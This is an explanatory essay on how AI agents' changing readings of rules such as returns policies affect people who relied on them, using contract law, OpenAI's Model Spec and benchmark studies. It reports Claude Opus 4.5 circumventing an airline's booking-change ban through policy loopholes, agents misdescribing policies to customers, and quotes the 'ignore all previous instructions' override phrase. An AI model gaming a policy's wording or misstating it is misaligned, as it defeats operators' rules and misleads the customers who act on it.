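# Reliance interests when an AI reinterprets rules others have already acted on

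## What goes wrong when an AI changes its reading of a rule?

Companies now give AI agents standing rules, such as refund policies or booking conditions, and leave the agents to apply them. Customers and suppliers read these rules, or see how the agent applies them, and spend money accordingly. The agent may later conclude that whoever wrote a rule meant something different from what the wording conveys. If it then applies the new reading, people who acted on the old one can lose money even though nobody has changed the text. Lawyers say these people have a reliance interest, meaning an interest in not ending up worse off for having acted on a promise or a rule.

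Suppose an online furniture shop publishes the rule "any item may be returned within 30 days for a full refund" and gives the same sentence to the AI agent that handles its returns. When the manager wrote the rule, the shop sold only stock items, which it could resell after a return, and the manager had only those in mind. Later the shop starts making chairs to each buyer's measurements, but nobody revisits the rule. Forty buyers order these chairs, change their minds and send them back within the 30 days. The agent notices that a chair made to one customer's measurements will be hard to sell to another, and it infers that the manager never meant the rule to cover made-to-measure items.

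That is a reasonable inference, and UK consumer law draws a similar line. People who buy at a distance usually have 14 days to change their minds, according to *Exemptions from the right to cancel consumer contracts*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. But regulation 28 of *The Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013* removes that right for goods "made to the consumer's specifications". So the manager's narrower purpose would be an ordinary one for a shop. The exclusion also makes the shop's sentence matter more to the chair buyers than to its other customers. If the shop turns away a lamp buyer, she can use her statutory right for the first 14 days, but a chair buyer who has simply changed her mind may have only the shop's sentence to rely on.

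### Two readings of one sentence

The shop is the operator, the company or person who deploys an AI and gives it standing instructions. The manager is the drafter, the person who wrote the rule. The literal reading is what the words convey to an ordinary competent reader, so "any item" includes a chair. The purposive reading is what the rule means given what the drafter wanted to achieve, so the rule probably covers only goods the shop can resell. That purpose doesn't change to suit the shop, so a rule written to allow refunds on lamps still covers lamps if the shop comes to regret offering them.

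Real models have followed both the letter and the spirit of a policy. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025, on τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which the model must help a customer while keeping to a company's policy. The airline in the test prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. The model found ways around the ban that complied with the policy's wording. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the passenger to a cabin where the policy allowed changes and then moved the flight. In the system card, the document that sets out a model's test results, Anthropic described this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. When the policy stated that the airline wanted to block every path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, described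 the upgrade route more favourably, as "legitimate", but added that in other contexts such cleverness could count as reward hacking, the gaming of a rule or objective in ways its author did not intend.

The passengers in that test were simulated, so nobody relied on the agent's reading of the rule. On a live site, a passenger might have bought a basic economy ticket because the agent had explained the upgrade route to her, and then found that the agent no longer allowed it the morning after someone added a sentence to the prompt.

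An edit like that can change how an agent reads a rule. In the chair example, the change comes from the agent's own reasoning about a case the manager did not foresee. Replacing the model could also change the reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports experiments on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to govern Claude's behaviour. The researchers used five open-weight models to represent the range of reasonable interpreters, reasoning that different models interpret rules differently by default. This suggests that a shop that replaces the model behind its returns agent may change its returns policy without anyone there deciding to.

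A customer can't tell these causes apart, because the wording of the rule stays the same. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's published rules for its models, says one merit of published rules is that they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". That constraint does not prevent an AI from interpreting the same words differently.

### Who relies, and on what

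A relying party is a person, a firm or another AI that changed its position because of a rule. The forty buyers, who deal with the agent directly, are the obvious ones. The agent has their names and order numbers, so it can write to them before doing anything else.

People who never deal with the agent may have as much at stake. For example, an interior designer might read the returns page, tell a client to order two chairs and send one back, and quote a fixed price for the room on that assumption. If the second chair can't be returned, the designer absorbs the cost. The agent can't warn her because it has no record of her.

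Other AI agents may also rely on a rule's wording. People can already have an agent make purchases for them, though the legal protection if something goes wrong is unclear, according to Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026). *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a deal-comparison service whose AI agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. An agent like that might take "any item" literally, list the shop as accepting returns on everything, and send it hundreds of customers who never saw the sentence themselves. The shop's own agent might be unable to tell those orders from the rest.

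Relying parties also differ in what they relied on. Some of the forty only read the returns page before buying a chair, so they relied on the published words. Others first asked the agent whether the rule covered a made-to-order chair, and it said yes, or they had returned one in the spring and received a refund. These buyers relied on the agent's earlier conduct, which they could cite even if the shop had never published the rule.

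In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an airline did not honour what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked and applied, but Air Canada refused. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

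PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still cites Moffatt's case as the moment firms' legal exposure became clear. It calls the underlying fault confabulation, in which a system that lacks an answer makes up something that sounds like policy. The returns agent has not confabulated, because the rule it applied was real, its first reading was the ordinary one, and its second is a fair guess at what the manager wanted. A chair buyer who read only the page can complain that the shop has stopped honouring an existing policy, but not that the agent invented one.

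### What one buyer stands to lose

How much she has lost depends on what one compares her position with. *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguished three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a promise. Later scholars have questioned how well this scheme describes what courts do, but it is still a convenient way to measure her loss.

One of the forty paid £150 for her chair. A rival workshop would have made her the same chair for £130 but took no returns, and she paid the extra £20 because she was not sure the chair would suit the room. It did not, and she spent £15 posting it back.

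| Interest | What a remedy would do | For this buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | Put her where she would be if the shop had kept to its words | £150, and the shop keeps the chair |
| Reliance | Put her where she would be if she had never acted on the rule | £35, and she gets the chair back |
| Restitution | Make the shop give up what it gained from her reliance | £20, and she gets the chair back |

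The expectation figure leaves out the postage because the shop promised only to refund the price, so she would have paid the carrier anyway. The reliance figure compares what happened with what would have happened without the returns rule. She has spent £165 and will own a chair once the shop sends it back at its own expense. Without the rule, she would have bought the same chair from the rival for £130. The difference is £35, of which £20 went to the shop for a right it now refuses to honour and £15 went to the carrier. Fuller and Perdue treated restitution, here the £20, as a special case of reliance, the part of the buyer's loss that the seller gains.

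The expectation interest is usually the largest of the three. In an example from Open Casebook's *13 Remedies*, a customer backs out of a $100,000 building job after the builder has spent $60,000, with another $30,000 of work still to do. The builder's expectation interest is $70,000, and the reliance interest is the $60,000 already spent. If the half-finished building is worth $40,000 to the customer, the restitution interest is $40,000.

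The buyer's £35 depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have bought no chair without a right to return it, putting her back where she started takes the full £165, with the chair going to the shop, and that is more than the rule promised her. The restitution figure also depends on what happens to the chair, because a shop that kept both the chair and the money would gain far more than £20. If the original figures hold for all forty buyers, and the shop sends the chairs back in the second and third cases, the totals are £6,000, £1,400 and £800. In the first case, the shop would also receive forty chairs cut to other people's measurements.

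Fuller and Perdue thought that ordinary standards of justice would put restitution first, reliance second and expectation last. They took their argument for putting restitution first from Aristotle. When the buyer loses £20 and the shop gains it, the gap between them grows by £40. The £15 the buyer paid the carrier widens the gap by only £15, because the shop didn't receive it.

Courts nevertheless routinely award the expectation measure, and much of the article tries to explain why. One reason is that reliance losses are hard to prove. Few of the forty will have kept a screenshot of the rival's price, whereas a £150 refund requires no inquiry into what each buyer would have done. The expectation measure also compensates people for other contracts they passed up. Suppose a second rival had offered the same chair at £150 with a right of return that it would have honoured. A buyer who chose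 this shop gave up that offer, so her reliance loss is also £150 in exchange for the chair. Fuller and Perdue argued that the two measures would always be equal in a perfect market. They added that buyers who expect to have to prove every loss will hesitate to rely on promises, and trade depends on people relying on them.

These arguments are much weaker for the interior designer, who made no bargain with the shop. The same difficulty arises with promises that courts enforce only because somebody acted on them. Fuller and Perdue reprinted a debate from the 1920s about such a promise, in which an uncle promises his nephew $1,000 and the nephew buys a car for $500. Samuel Williston, the leading American contracts scholar of the day, thought the uncle owed $1,000. His questioner, a Mr. Coudert, saw no reason to give the nephew more than the price of the car.

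An adjudicator can also state one measure of damages and award another. In Moffatt's case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal set out to restore the position Moffatt would have been in without the chatbot's misleading answer, which is a reliance measure. It accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. But it awarded C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. That difference is the value of the chatbot's promise, so in substance Moffatt received the expectation measure.

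### When the reading widens

Changing from a narrow reading to a broad one can also hurt people. Suppose the agent had read the rule narrowly from the day the chairs went on sale and refused every return. One buyer it refused in March then sold her £150 chair to a neighbour for £60. In May the agent looks again at "any item", concludes that the words plainly include chairs, and begins to pay. The first buyer has £60 and no chair to return, while a buyer who returns a chair in May gets £150.

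The shop can also be a relying party. The manager saw that no chairs were coming back, priced them with no allowance for returns, and signed a contract with a workshop that takes nothing back. The wider reading then applies to chairs whose prices assumed the narrow one. In both cases, the party relied on the agent's conduct, which contradicted the published words, so going back to the literal reading causes the loss.

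The CMA gives a similar example, in which an AI agent processes refund requests and does not always take account of the firm's extended returns policy. The CMA holds the firm as responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, and tells the firm to refine the prompts quickly. This corrects the agent's reading for later customers, but it does not help a customer who took a refusal as final and has since sold the goods.

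## What do AI developers tell models to do when wording and purpose diverge?

An AI agent looks for the purpose behind a rule partly because its developer trained it to. OpenAI publishes the guidance it trains its models to follow in its Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider both the wording of its instructions and the intent behind them, and explains whose instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI last revised the spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with an earlier one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, though some other changes matter to people like the chair buyers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than of what a particular agent will do.

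### Whose instructions count

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command with five levels, and gives some text no authority. It calls a company that builds on its models a developer, so the shop is the developer in the furniture example.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | In the furniture shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, in the spec only | A ban on breaking the law |
| System | OpenAI, in the spec or in a message to the model | Probably nothing about returns |
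| Developer | The shop | "Any item may be returned within 30 days for a full refund" |
| User | A buyer talking to the agent | "Please refund my chair" |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override | The tone of the agent's reply |
| No authority | The agent's own messages, results from its tools, quoted text | The agent's earlier "yes" to a buyer |

When instructions conflict, a model follows the higher-ranked one. It refuses a buyer who asks for a refund after 45 days, because the shop's 30-day limit outranks her request. The case of the chairs is different because the buyers and the shop both cite the same developer-level sentence and disagree about what it means.

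OpenAI says that lower-level content, including the model's own previous messages, should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. The model should also generally refuse to argue with users about how higher-level instructions apply. These rules are meant to prevent manipulation, for instance by a user who types "ignore all previous instructions" or cleverly argues that the rules permit something they forbid.

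The same precaution may hurt honest customers. A buyer who points out that "any item" plainly includes a chair is arguing about how the shop's instruction applies. Another buyer asked the agent before ordering, and it told her she could return a made-to-order chair. Her best evidence is the agent's own message, which has no authority. A model that followed this passage strictly would disregard her transcript when deciding what the rule meant.

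The passage may not apply that broadly, because "higher-level principles" could refer mainly to OpenAI's own rules, and the examples of manipulation are very different from a customer holding a receipt. Even on the strict reading, it covers only what the rule means and doesn't settle whether the shop should honour an answer its agent has already given.

### When an instruction stops applying

OpenAI tells its models to gather every instruction that might bear on a request before acting, and to discard those that do not apply. A model should discard an instruction if it is misaligned with a higher-level instruction, if a later message at the same level has superseded it, or if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken.

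An instruction is misaligned if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level instruction. If the manager told the agent to refuse every lamp return, the root-level ban on breaking the law would override that instruction, because online buyers have a statutory right to cancel. The forty chair buyers lack that right, so unless the law holds the shop to its published promise on some other ground, nothing at a higher level stops the agent from turning them away.

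The test for superseded instructions is harsher on people who have already bought. If the manager adds "no returns on made-to-measure goods" on 1 June, the new sentence replaces the old one to the extent that they conflict. OpenAI wrote the test for conversations, where people may change their minds from one message to the next, and it has no transitional provision. When a buyer who ordered in May asks for a refund on 2 June, the agent applies the new instruction, just as it would to someone who ordered that morning with the new sentence on the screen. If the manager thinks to add "for orders placed from 1 June", the agent would have to respect that date, and the May buyer would be protected.

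The agent's own change of mind seems to fit "suspected mistake" best, though OpenAI's example is a user who forgets a "not". The manager made no such slip, because the rule fitted everything the shop sold at the time. OpenAI does not make clear whether a rule that has become too broad counts as a mistake.

If it does, the agent has two conflicting directions. One is that inapplicable instructions should "typically be ignored", so the agent would refuse chairs on its own authority. The other is that when someone may have made a mistake, the agent should err on the side of asking before it takes any potentially costly action. The second direction is more specific, so it probably takes priority whenever money is at stake.

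### Whose wishes guide the reading

The fullest guidance on wording and purpose is in OpenAI's section "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions". OpenAI tells the model to look past the literal wording to the underlying intent and context, and to consider the plausible goals and preferences of "stakeholders", who include developers, users, third parties and OpenAI itself.

So the wishes of the forty buyers matter, and so do those of the interior designer who has never contacted the agent. The model considers these preferences to help it interpret the instruction, but the designer's hope of returning a chair is very weak evidence of what the manager meant when writing the rule. It is better evidence of what the manager would want now, since a shop that sells to designers might rather absorb one refund than lose a regular customer. OpenAI does not specify whether the model should estimate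 the drafter's original purpose or present preference, and for the chairs these could lead to opposite results.

When stakeholders want different things, the model should focus on what the higher-level authority and the overall purpose of the situation imply, which favours the shop. A third party's interests can inform the reading, but the text doesn't give them a fixed weight, or any extra weight if the third party has already spent money.

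OpenAI also limits how far the model may go in serving a purpose it has inferred, by telling it never to pursue goals that the instructions do not directly state or logically dictate. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. A neighbouring section, "No other objectives", forbids it to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. The returns agent therefore can't use its own view of fairness as a reason to pay all forty buyers. It would be equally unjustified in refusing chairs to save the shop £6,000, since nobody asked it to protect the shop's margins.

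### The car for a dollar

OpenAI gives the example of a sales bot that a car dealer has authorised to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue. A user tells the bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. OpenAI says the bot should briefly refuse. It classes the request as a malicious instruction that conflicts with the developer's implicit instructions. The bot has to infer that "deals" does not include giving cars away.

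Similarly, a recipe app's agent should decline to discuss the latest sports news, even though nobody has forbidden the subject, because an off-topic request violates the spirit of the developer's instructions. In both cases, as with the chairs, the purposive reading gives the user less than the words might allow.

But neither user has relied on anything. The person asking for a $1 car has paid nothing, is openly trying to override the dealer, and knows that the dealer would object. Almost any theory of interpretation would support the refusal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases, and the same criticism applies to this older example.

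A harder version of OpenAI's example would have a smaller error and a customer who had already acted on it. Suppose the bot misreads the catalogue and offers a car at $14,000 when the dealer meant to ask $16,000. The customer accepts and sells her old car that afternoon. The next morning the bot notices its error. The law has tests for mistakes that the other side should have spotted, but this one would be hard to spot. OpenAI's example settles what the bot should say when someone first asks for an absurd price, but it doesn't cover what the bot should do once a customer has relied on a mistaken offer.

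### Asking first and limiting the damage

When an instruction seems to conflict with what the person wants, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. OpenAI says to ask "the user", but sometimes uses that word to mean either the user or the developer. The difference matters in a returns chat, where only the buyer is present and she can't explain what the manager meant. The shop has to give the agent a way to reach the manager.

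The shop can also decide in advance when the agent must stop. OpenAI requires a model that acts independently to have an agreed scope, which covers the tasks it may do, the money it may spend and when it must seek approval. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to £1,000 in total on made-to-measure goods without approval. At £150 a chair, the agent can refund six buyers before it must ask. The manager then learns of the problem early, but six buyers have been refunded while thirty-four are still waiting, and the spending limit doesn't justify treating them differently.

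If the manager then decides to refuse the rest, the agent may object. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who can politely push back and then respects the final decision. The agent could point out that these customers bought while the page still promised refunds on any item, but it could not overrule the manager on that ground alone.

While it waits for an answer, the agent should limit irreversible harm. OpenAI asks for methods that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users", which is the wording that comes closest to protecting the designer. It appears in a section on side effects, whose examples include buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. Refusing a refund is not obviously a side effect, because deciding on refunds is the agent's whole task. The wording is broad enough to cover a refusal, but the section has no example of someone who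 loses out by trusting an instruction that the model now interprets differently.

OpenAI also prefers steps that the model can reverse by itself to steps that need the user's help to undo. This gives the agent some reason to withhold a refund, because it can correct a wrongful refusal by paying later but can recover a wrongful refund only if the buyer sends the money back. However, a buyer who believes the refusal is final may sell her chair, like the one who got £60 from a neighbour, and a later refund would not return it. The preference for reversible steps therefore also supports telling buyers that the decision is still open, which would avoid much of that harm.

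### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure based on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarised that value as understanding what people want rather than following instructions word for word. Taken alone, the summary suggests that the returns agent should apply the manager's purpose and refuse the chairs.

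The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new spec are more cautious. They describe two ways to fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases that people did not fully anticipate, such as the made-to-measure chairs. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI says the model may raise considerations the person has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". The same applies to instructions from developers.

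The new text is clearer than the 2025 wording. The agent predicts that the manager would exclude made-to-measure goods if asked. Under the new text, that prediction is a reason to ask the manager, who has not yet excluded anything. The passage does not settle what should happen to a chair that arrives before the manager replies, or whether the manager's answer should apply to chairs already bought.

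The new version also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This seems to rule out the kind of workaround Claude Opus 4.5 found in the simulated airline test. The instruction covers an AI that evades a limit, but it gives no guidance about a customer who bought a ticket in good faith because an agent had told her the route was open.

Two other changes affect people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value OpenAI calls care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Shopkeepers plausibly have a norm of honouring the returns policy that was on display when a customer paid, so an agent now has a better reason in the Model Spec to consider the date of an order.

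The second change weakens a protection. In 2025 the section on side effects was at root level, so a developer could not switch it off. OpenAI has now moved it to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports the view of Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That may be right for someone directing their own agent, but the chair buyers don't direct the shop's agent, and a developer can override a user-level default without asking them. A shop could write "apply the current policy to all returns, whatever the effect on earlier customers", and the side-effects section would no longer prevent the agent from complying, though other parts of the spec, such as the ban on breaking the law, still might.

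### Which version the model follows

OpenAI revises the spec often enough that a change could fall between a purchase and a return. *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an update on 18 August, about ten weeks before the October update. Under the 2025 text, a model may pursue only the goals that follow from its applicable instructions and from "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on", and it must ignore earlier, later and alternative versions.

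The clause gives some stability. A model that finds a newer spec online should not immediately change its behaviour, and a user can't change that behaviour by pasting in a different edition.

The clause does little for someone who has relied on an older model, because the version that applies depends on the model's training, not on the date of her purchase. Suppose she orders a chair on Monday, and on Wednesday the shop moves its agent to a newer model trained on a later version. When she asks for a refund on Friday, the new model applies the later version. A clause designed to protect her would have applied Monday's version. She also cannot easily find out which version either model was trained on, since training can lag behind the published text, as OpenAI noted in March 2026. The clause also covers only OpenAI's own document, so it does not fix the shop's returns rule, or the agent's reading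 of that rule, at any date.

### Why write rules down

In the same March post, OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing detailed rules when it could train a model on a few broad goals. One is accountability, because a public text helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or intended. Another is coordination, because staff in research, product, legal and policy teams can discuss the same document in the same terms. Explicit rules also make behaviour more predictable across similar prompts, since one piece of guidance replaces many separate judgement calls. Finally, the spec gives testers a list of behaviours to check, and OpenAI released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, alongside the post.

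The company considered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent model should not need detailed rules. It replied that intelligence can often replace such rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot determine which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no text to debate and the model would make every decision.

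Much of this reasoning carries over to a shop's returns policy. OpenAI observes that a model can rely only on what it sees in the current interaction and rarely knows a person's full situation. The returns agent can't see the designer's quote or a comparison service's listing. If the agent applies the rule as written, it doesn't have to guess at such things, and outsiders can plan without consulting it.

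An instruction to follow the spirit of a rule gives up some of that advantage. The objection to this approach, sometimes called "do what I mean", is that outsiders can read what the drafter wrote but often can't tell what the drafter meant. In the 2025 spec, OpenAI justified its written defaults partly for a similar reason: working out the answers from broad principles on the fly makes a model "less predictable for people".

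The objection has little force when everyone can see the purpose. Nobody plans a budget around a $1 car, and a bot that sold one would surprise far more people than a bot that refused. The objection has much more force for the chairs, because a first-time buyer who reads "any item" cannot know that the manager was thinking only of stock goods. The designer is in between, since she may know from experience that shops seldom take back made-to-measure furniture. OpenAI tells the model to use context and background knowledge when it looks for intent, but the letter-and-spirit section does not distinguish a purpose that customers could have worked out from one that only the manager knew.

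Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's deontological principles, meaning rules about which actions are right or wrong in themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Mowshowitz's earlier *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* described a previous version as a deontological chain of command combined with particular rules for safety and performance.

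A model trained for good character might treat the forty buyers fairly even without a provision on reliance, because a decent shopkeeper would not change the terms after taking the money. Another model of equally good character might treat it as disloyal to cost its employer £6,000 over a case the manager never considered. A customer choosing a chair could not easily tell in advance how the shop's agent would decide.

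## How do current models read rules in practice?

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, five models judged the same chatbot replies against the same rules and often disagreed. A shop's choice of model may therefore affect its refunds.

### Five judges and 56 rules

Anthropic's original principles helped a model choose between two replies, and the researchers rewrote each principle as a command. For example, a principle favouring the reply that most encouraged freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood became a command to encourage them in every reply. Some rules are more concrete, such as a ban on giving specific medical advice.

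The replies came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers set aside 5,000 English conversations of moderate length and tried all 56 rules on 1,000 of them. Each judge saw one rule, the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then answered yes or no to whether the reply complied and gave a confidence score but no reasons.

The researchers measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If a share *p* of the judges think a reply complies, the score for that conversation is:

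−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when the judges all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Suppose three of five judges think that refusing to refund a chair complies with the shop's returns rule. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97. A four-to-one split would score 0.72. In a three-to-two split, six of the ten pairs of judges disagree, so a shop that swapped one of these models for another at random would change the decision 60% of the time.

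For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, with an average score of 0.81. Based on these two figures, the five judges must have split three to two about half the time. Swapping one judge for another at random would change nearly half of the verdicts.

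Much of this disagreement may come from rules that don't fit the conversation. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, the reply probably won't mention equality, and a judge that can answer only yes or no has to decide whether that omission breaks the rule. This problem is less likely with a returns policy, since a customer who cites it wants a refund. The judges are also fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best. The study is therefore good evidence that models can read the same sentence differently, but weak evidence of how often modern returns agents would.

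### Following the words or the purpose

The researchers also told the judges how to read the rules, using twelve strategies they wrote drawing on *Reading Law*, a treatise on legal interpretation by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under the Narrow strategy, the judge is to apply the words as a reasonable person would understand them, without inferring any further purpose. Under the Broad strategy, the judge is to serve the purpose a reasonable designer of the rule would have had, even if that means departing from the literal text. These correspond to the literal and purposive readings of the shop's rule.

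To find out which strategy the models favour when none is prescribed, the researchers took the conversations in which Narrow and Broad produced opposite verdicts and checked which one matched the judge's verdict without instructions. On average, all five models leaned towards Broad, though this varied by rule. Broad dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most models read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly.

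The models' lean toward Broad doesn't mean they would be generous to customers. The manager wanted to refund only goods the shop could resell, so a judge following Broad would probably exclude the chairs. But the models' unprompted verdicts also often matched a strategy called General Terms, under which general words keep their general scope. A judge following General Terms would let "any item" cover a chair. Both strategies extend the reach of a rule like "be harmless", so the study can't distinguish them as the chair case does.

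Prescribing a strategy usually reduced disagreement among the judges. To save computing costs, the researchers tested this on only the five rules with the most disagreement, using all 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average disagreement with no strategy and with three of the twelve strategies. The last of the three, Surplus Meaning, tells the judge to give every word some effect.

| Rule | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Surplus Meaning |
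| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise a right to universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Average of the five | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

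Narrow and Broad reduced disagreement between models by almost the same amount, so sticking to the words had no clear advantage. Surplus Meaning reduced disagreement more than either. Applied to the shop's rule, Surplus Meaning would favour the buyers, because "any" adds little to "any item" unless it brings in items a reader might otherwise leave out.

These averages come from five vague rules. Part of the improvement may be due to a warning that many rules contain ambiguities, which the judges saw in the prompts that prescribed a strategy but not in the prompt without one. Some strategies also created disagreement in conversations where the judges had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, Surplus Meaning was the only one of the twelve strategies that removed more disagreement than it created.

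### Rewriting the rule

An operator can also reduce disagreement by rewording the rules. The researchers had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge replies under all twelve strategies, and trained a smaller model to reword each rule so that the twelve verdicts would match. The training reward gave 80% of its weight to agreement and 20% to staying close to the original text.

Revising the wording worked well on the five rules tested. For a rule about torture, slavery and cruelty, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" these things, while the revision only forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A reply about spreadsheets clearly satisfies the revision, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, a model following the revision no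 longer has to speak up against cruelty, so anyone who had relied on that requirement would have lost that assurance.

A simpler method, which prompted a model for revisions and kept whichever produced the most agreement, sometimes produced very poor revisions. The human reviewers rejected one that turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

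The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee the result the rule-maker intended. The shop could end the argument about chairs by writing "any item, including one made to order" or "any stock item". Either version should bring disagreement close to zero, but only the first would give the buyers their refunds.

### The basic economy ticket

In the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the ban on changing basic economy bookings by upgrading the passenger first. The part of its reasoning that Anthropic published shows that it read the policy closely. It noted that one sentence expressly allowed every passenger to change cabin while keeping the same flights, and it combined this with the permission for passengers in higher cabins to change flights. It also noted that upgrading first would cost the customer more.

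Its other workaround, cancelling the booking and making a new one, has weaker support in the policy's text. It assumes that the two steps are not a "modification", whereas the policy explicitly permitted each step of the upgrade route.

According to Anthropic, empathy appeared to drive this behaviour. When a simulated passenger needed to move a flight after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". Several versions that Anthropic tested during development kept finding loopholes, though nobody had told them to look. The five judges in the earlier study tended to read rules by their purpose, but they were grading finished replies and had no customer to help. An agent dealing with a distressed customer may read a rule differently.

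People also disagreed about whether the model had done well. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal, so the upgrade was marked as a failure. When Microsoft announced the model on its platform, it presented the chaining of upgrades, cancellations and rebookings as a strength. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported asking several models what the agent should have done. Opus's answer described the decision as hard but leaned towards helping the passenger, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline. This check was informal, but it suggests that the passenger's chance of getting help would depend on which company's model the airline used.

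Anthropic advised businesses to write more precise policies, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. A more precise policy helps both the airline and the passengers who read it before they book, since those passengers can see that the upgrade route is not allowed.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Anthropic used a later version, τ²-bench, so that count doesn't directly apply, but it found problems there too. After Anthropic corrected them, Opus 4.5's score rose from about 70% to 88%. The corrections fixed several faults besides the loopholes, so the rise doesn't show how often the model used the loopholes.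 Anthropic recommends against relying on the uncorrected airline section to measure whether a model follows policy.

### What agents tell customers about a policy

A customer relies on what an agent tells her, but the airline benchmark mostly checks what the agent did to the booking. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined both. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in the original τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the transcripts. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking the policy, misdescribing it or ignoring what the customer asked for.

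The table shows how often each agent acted within the policy and how often it described the policy accurately, across all runs.

| Agent | Retail: acted within policy | Retail: described it accurately | Airline: acted within policy | Airline: described it accurately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 83% | 84% | 88% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73% | 80% | 77% | 81% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50% | 66% | 36% | 49% |

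In the retail tasks, GPT-5 acted within the policy more often than it described the policy correctly. A customer who plans around the description can lose money even when the agent handles her order properly. In the airline tasks, Kimi told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that didn't exist. Mistral told another that Gold members could check one free bag, when the policy allowed three or four. At a real airline, the first customer might book early because she thinks she can cancel for free, and the second might pay to ship a suitcase separately.

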